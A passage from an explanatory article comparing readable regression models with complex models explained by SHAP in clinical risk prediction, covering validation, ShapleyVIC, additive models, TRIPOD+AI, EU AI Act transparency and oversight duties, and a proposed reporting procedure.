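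Such an experiment could give all the clinicians the same regression and predicted risks, and vary only the display. Half would see each coefficient multiplied by the patient's value for that variable, and half would see the SHAP chart. Any difference in their decisions would then come from the display. If some predictions were badly wrong, the experiment could also show which display made the errors easier to catch.

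## Which explanation to give clinicians: the competing answers

Researchers give different advice on what clinicians should see. Some want hospitals to use only models that are simple enough to read. Others would keep a complex model and either explain it with SHAP or leave out the explanation and test the model more thoroughly. Another proposal is to report how important each predictor is across hundreds of good models instead of just one.

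### Using a readable model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that simple and complex models usually predict about equally well when the data are a table of meaningful variables, such as age and blood pressure. A separate explanation of a complex model must also be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be a copy of it. If a readable model predicts as well, a complex one adds a risk of misunderstanding without benefiting patients.

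Readability can also improve the predictions. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and correcting them. A hospital could benefit in the same way if someone reading a table of coefficients asked why an impossibly short clotting time predicted clots.

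Users can also see what a readable model leaves out. Rudin contrasts this with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Many judges may not know that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS also requires over 130 entries. If 1% of entries were wrong, 73% of COMPAS forms would contain at least one mistake, compared with 6% of SORT forms, which have six entries.

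The evidence that simple models predict as well as complex ones is limited, because the 145 comparisons that Hu cites looked only at AUC. Of the 71 studies in that analysis, 56 did not report calibration, and only one reported clinical utility (whether using the model would lead to better decisions). Regressions also aren't always readable. Rudin points out that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, and the kidney donor regression had around 500 predictors.

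Even a short, readable model can mislead people. Ning, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Variable importance analysis with interpretable machine learning for fair risk prediction*, studied 7,490 people in Singapore whose hearts stopped outside hospital and started again after resuscitation. Of these, 15.4% survived for 30 days or until they left hospital. An automatic selection procedure reduced 20 candidate predictors to 11, including these:

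| Predictor | Odds ratio for survival |
|---|---|
| Heart rhythm treatable with a shock | 6.62 |
| Drugs before reaching hospital | 0.49 |
| Advanced airway device before reaching hospital | 0.23 |
| Malay instead of Chinese | 0.64 |
| Age | 0.97 |

Someone who read these as causes would tell ambulance crews to stop giving drugs and using airway devices. A more likely explanation is that patients whose hearts restarted quickly needed neither. The age figure is also misleading, because the paper labels it as the effect of ten years when it is almost certainly the effect of one, given that the median age was 59 among survivors and 69 among those who died.

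Correlated predictors are a problem here too. In a second regression that includes defibrillation, the odds ratio for a shockable rhythm falls from 6.62 to 4.96, and defibrillation has an odds ratio of 1.38. Multiplying 4.96 by 1.38 gives 6.8, close to the original 6.62, so the two predictors probably share an effect that the first regression attributed entirely to the rhythm.

Rudin would presumably reply that people can see these problems in a readable model and argue about them. A forest trained on the same records would probably have learned the same associations, and a SHAP chart would have made them harder to identify. That is a good reason to prefer the regression, but it concerns only how the model works, and a paramedic who withheld a drug because of the 0.49 would have understood the model correctly and still made a dangerous mistake.

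### Keeping the complex model and explaining it with SHAP

The argument for SHAP is that complex models predict better than simpler ones on some datasets, and refusing to use them there would mean accepting worse predictions. Clinicians may not need to understand the whole model if SHAP shows them which variables most influenced the prediction for their patient.

Zhang and colleagues set three conditions for using such explanations. Researchers should check that the explanations make clinical sense for the cohort and for individual patients, and repeat the analysis to see whether the leading predictors keep their ranks and directions. They should also check that these predictors have a plausible causal connection with the outcome. A model fails if its main explanations depend mostly on predictors without such a connection.

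Zhang and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts *E. coli* infection in intensive care. Other researchers developed it from the records of 52,554 patients, 7.9% of whom were infected, and chose a support vector machine from eight types of model. Its AUC was 0.745, which Zhang and colleagues call modest. The leading predictors by SHAP were gender, age, sepsis, sedative use and potassium.

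The causal condition is hard to apply, as the sedative example shows. Sedatives don't cause *E. coli* infections, but heavily sedated patients often have urinary catheters, which can cause them. One reviewer might reject the predictor as implausible, while another might accept it because of the catheters. The condition could also lead researchers to reject a useful predictor because nobody has thought of a mechanism yet.

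Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong somewhere applies less well to SHAP than to a simple model built to imitate a complex one. A patient's SHAP values can be an exactly correct division of that patient's prediction, but they don't contain enough information to reproduce the model's predictions for other patients. Rudin suggests calling the output of many explanation methods "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and that name suits SHAP.

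A more serious problem is that a SHAP chart doesn't show the choices behind it. In the SORT example, the urgency of the 82-year-old woman's operation contributed 5.7 percentage points, 1.16 in log-odds, or nothing, depending on the scale and the background patients. A surgeon would see only one of these numbers, with no explanation of which scale and background patients produced it.

Developers could fix much of this by choosing the comparison in advance and printing it beside the chart, for example "compared with the average surgical patient at this hospital". Regression tables also depend on hidden choices, such as the reference category, but a reader with the full equation can change it by subtraction. Switching to a different version of SHAP requires the model and the background patients' data, which a hospital that buys commercial software may not have.

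### Testing the model instead of explaining it

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that explanations for individual patients are too unreliable to support decisions. They recommend thorough validation, both internal (on patients from the same source as the training data) and external (on patients from elsewhere), as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. They also warn against requiring explainability before a model is used in a clinic.

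*Beware explanations from AI in health care* similarly advises against adding post-hoc explanations to black-box devices. A substantial proportion of the AI-based medical devices that the US FDA has cleared or approved are black boxes, so requiring explanations for them would in practice mean adding post-hoc ones.

Validation can reveal errors that SHAP values cannot. If the septic shock models had learned from misfiled clotting times, their predictions would probably get worse at a hospital that recorded the test correctly, but the SHAP values would still accurately describe the faulty models. Validation also measures the accuracy of predictions, which benefits patients directly, but in several experiments explanations did not help clinicians notice wrong predictions.

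But validation describes groups, and a doctor has to decide whether to trust one prediction. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 5,000 patients, 100 of whom have a rare condition, and the model predicts a 5% risk of death for each of those 100. If eight of them die instead of five, the true risk may be much higher than predicted, but even if the prediction were correct, there would be about a 13% chance of eight or more deaths. So the hospital couldn't tell whether the model works for these patients.

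Good average performance can also hide a single wrong entry. If a clerk recorded the 82-year-old woman's urgent operation as planned, SORT would give her a risk of 3.7% instead of 17%. A SHAP chart might reveal the error, but so would a plain list of the values entered, which is easier to check and involves no choice of background. Software can also flag missing or impossible values, and a hospital can monitor whether predicted risks still match its patients' outcomes.

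These checks wouldn't catch a model that uses correct entries in a strange way. For example, the unconstrained prostate cancer models sometimes predicted better survival for a more advanced cancer. Changing the stage and rerunning the model would reveal this, so some form of explanation is useful to the people who test the model, even if the doctors who use it never see it.

### Importance across many good models

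The Shapley variable importance cloud, or ShapleyVIC, is the method behind the 350 intensive-care regressions that disagreed about creatinine. It measures importance across a large sample of models that predict almost as well as the best one. Ning, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ShapleyVIC*, the guidebook for the software, explain how to use it. For a logistic regression, it works like this:

1. Fit an ordinary regression. Its coefficients are the ones with the lowest loss on the training data. The loss for one patient is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and the model's loss is the average over all patients.
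2. Draw other sets of coefficients at random around the best ones, allowing for the correlations between them. Discard any set whose loss is more than 5% above the minimum, and keep 250 to 350 of the rest.
3. For each of these models, use Shapley's formula to divide the total reduction in loss among the predictors. The reduction is measured against predicting the average risk for everyone.
4. Combine the results as though each model were a separate study in a meta-analysis. This gives each predictor an average importance and a 95% prediction interval, the range in which its importance in another good model would probably fall.
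5. Call a predictor significant if its whole interval is above zero.

Step 3 uses SAGE, which divides the improvement in predictions among the predictors and therefore requires patients' outcomes, whereas SHAP divides a prediction and doesn't. Like the original SHAP, SAGE is computed differently from how it is defined. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* explains that the definition respects correlations between predictors, but the software fills in withheld values as though there were none. This can give strongly correlated predictors large negative values. ShapleyVIC removes the minus sign for any predictor with a VIF above 2, a fix the paper describes as pragmatic.

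The 5% margin matters a great deal. In the cardiac arrest data, predicting a 15.4% chance of survival for everyone gives a loss of 0.43. If the best regression reduces this to 0.29, the margin allows a loss of up to 0.305, so a model can lose about a tenth of the improvement and still count as good. A predictor responsible for less than a tenth of the improvement could therefore be absent from some of these models.

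The margin also affects which predictors are significant. The prediction interval is approximately

average importance ± 1.97 × √(τ² + variance of the average)

where τ is the standard deviation of the predictor's importance between models. With 250 models, the variance of the average is tiny, so the width of the interval depends almost entirely on τ. A wider margin lets in more varied models and increases τ. "Significant" therefore means that nearly all the models within the margin rely on the predictor. It does not have the same meaning as a significant coefficient.

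The first test of ShapleyVIC, on data about criminal reoffending, shows the difference. In the best regression, the coefficient for race was 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.52), and race ranked second of six predictors by SHAP. With ShapleyVIC, the importance of race was not significant. In six of the near-optimal models that the guidebook prints, the coefficient for race ranges from −0.11 to 0.90.

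The coefficient for race was almost eight times its standard error, so race did carry some information that the other predictors lacked. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* suggests that the importance of race in the SHAP analysis was probably random noise, which can't be right given that coefficient. By a rough calculation, though, leaving race out would increase the loss by less than 1%, so a model could predict nearly as well without it.

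### What ShapleyVIC found in Singapore

In the cardiac arrest study, Ning and colleagues sampled 250 regressions and found that 13 of the 20 predictors were significant. Initial heart rhythm was the most important, followed by use of an advanced airway device. Sex ranked 11th, but its interval was too wide for it to be significant. Race was not significant either.

They then excluded the seven non-significant predictors and ran the automatic selection again. The resulting regression used nine predictors, not including race, and had an AUC of 0.861 in new patients. The original regression, which used 11 predictors including race, had 0.860, and a random forest with all 20 predictors had 0.861.

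Ning and colleagues see this as a step towards fairer prediction, although they acknowledge that ShapleyVIC does not assess fairness directly. An equal AUC doesn't show that removing race was harmless. In the original regression, if a Chinese patient had a 15% chance of survival, an otherwise identical Malay patient had a 10% chance. If that difference was real, the new regression may overestimate survival for Malay patients, who made up 16% of the cohort, with little effect on the AUC. Comparing predicted and actual survival in each ethnic group would reveal any overestimate.

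ShapleyVIC also identified mostly the same predictors in samples of only 500 patients, whereas only two consistently had significant p-values in an ordinary regression. One likely reason is that p-values tend to rise as the sample shrinks, while the 5% margin is fixed. False positives became more common in small samples, and the results were unstable with 150 patients.

The same study's comparison with machine learning is less informative because it ranked the forest's predictors by impurity importance, which favours predictors with many possible splits. All six continuous predictors ranked above every categorical one, including heart rhythm. SHAP might have given a more sensible order.

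A doctor uses one model, and a ShapleyVIC average over 250 others doesn't explain that model's predictions. The method is more useful earlier, when researchers are choosing predictors. *A novel interpretable machine learning system to generate clinical risk scores* uses it to build a score for early death or unplanned readmission. ShapleyVIC can also show when a ranking shouldn't be taken too seriously. In the intensive-care data, for example, six of the top seven predictors by SHAP stayed in the top seven, but the order of the others changed more.

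The calculation is slow. The main cardiac arrest analysis took about 17 hours on 15 processor cores, and Ning and colleagues advise first reducing the predictors to fewer than 50.

### Readable curves

The clinical studies of ShapleyVIC used ordinary regressions, which cannot show that very high and very low temperatures are both dangerous unless someone adds a curve. Sampling more regressions would not help. An additive model replaces each coefficient with a curve, and can also include selected pairs of predictors:

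log-odds = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that learns these curves from small decision trees. It cycles through the predictors, each time fitting a tree on one predictor alone to correct a little of the remaining error. After thousands of rounds, it adds up each predictor's trees to make one curve. It then tests pairs of predictors for interactions that further improve the predictions. A clinician can read off the temperature curve exactly what the model adds to the log-odds at 35 °C or 40 °C.

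This removes some of the difference between coefficients and SHAP values. For a predictor that isn't in any pair, the interventional SHAP value is the height of its curve at the patient's value minus the curve's average height over the background patients. In the temperature example, an additive model would learn the curve that the straight-line regression missed, and its SHAP values would match those of the more complex model. The model could also have a separate term for "not tested", so that a doctor could distinguish the effect of a high lactate from the effect of ordering the test.

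Correlated predictors are still a problem, because the data can't show which of two nearly identical blood pressure readings matters. Training takes small steps and visits every predictor in turn, so similar predictors tend to share their effect, whereas in ordinary boosted trees the first one chosen can get most of it. Additive models with pairwise interactions also miss interactions between three or more predictors, and 20 curves take longer to read than 20 coefficients. Still, comparing a forest with an additive model is a better test of whether the forest is worth using than comparing it with a regression that has only straight lines.

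### What TRIPOD+AI and European law require

The TRIPOD+AI guideline covers what authors should report and leaves the choice of model to them. In Zhang and colleagues' summary, authors should describe their data, how they prepared and split them, why they chose a type of model and how they tuned it. They should also report discrimination, calibration and clinical utility, consider fairness, state the study's limitations and address data and code sharing. Zhang and colleagues propose their own checks because the guideline focuses on complete reporting and gives less guidance on testing explanations. Authors could therefore probably follow it without stating which version of SHAP they used.

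Article 13 of the EU AI Act will require companies that sell high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for users, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. Where relevant, they must also cover its performance for specific groups, the input data it needs and any capabilities that help explain its output.

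*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires that the people responsible for human oversight be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output.

Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 mentions SHAP or requires a readable model, so a company could probably comply using either approach. A SHAP chart might help a hospital interpret the output, as Article 13 requires, but it could also worsen the automation bias described in Article 14 if it persuades doctors to accept wrong predictions.

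These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists medical devices among these products, so the later date will probably matter most for clinical prediction software.

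The preamble to the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Companies that follow the official standards can presume that they comply with the matching parts of the law. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), lists only one such standard published for high-risk systems, on quality management. It is therefore still unclear how much explanation regulators will expect.

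### A reporting procedure

Authors who want to compare a regression with a more complex model don't have to wait for those standards. The following steps combine recommendations from the research on SHAP, model stability and clinical prediction:

1. Fit the best regression or additive model that the data support, and test it and the complex model on the same new patients. Report calibration and clinical utility as well as AUC.
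2. Apply the same measure, such as mean absolute SHAP, to both models. List the regression's coefficients separately, with their units and reference categories.
3. State whether the SHAP values are interventional or conditional, whether they are in log-odds or probabilities, which patients form the background, and which software version produced them.
4. Refit both models on resampled patients and give an interval for each predictor's rank.
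5. Report correlated predictors as a group, adding each patient's SHAP values before taking absolute values.
6. For any categorical predictor with many values, shuffle its labels, refit the model and report how much importance the meaningless version receives.
7. Write that the model used a predictor, not that the predictor causes the outcome.

For step 4, Zhang and colleagues suggest 1,000 resamples but don't say whether to refit the model each time. Refitting is slower, but it matters more because most of the instability in Caraker and colleagues' neural networks came from retraining.

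Step 5 works best if authors choose the groups before they see the ranking. A group of ten laboratory tests will often outrank any single predictor simply because it has ten members, so authors who have already seen the ranking could move a favourite topic to the top by adding predictors to its group. They should also report the number of predictors in each group.

A results section that followed these steps might contain a passage like this (the numbers are invented): "Age ranked first in both models in every resample. Lactate ranked 2nd in the forest (interval 1st to 4th) and 7th in the regression (5th to 10th). Most of this difference disappeared when we added a term for 'not tested' to the regression." A doctor could learn from this that lactate ranked higher in the forest mainly because of who was tested, which a rank correlation between the two models would not have shown.

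The wording in step 7 matters because clinicians may mistake what caused a model's output for what causes a disease. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, warns of this confusion. For the 82-year-old woman, it is correct to write that SORT predicted a higher risk partly because her operation was urgent. But postponing the operation and recording it as planned would not necessarily lower her risk, and the delay could kill her if she had a perforated bowel.
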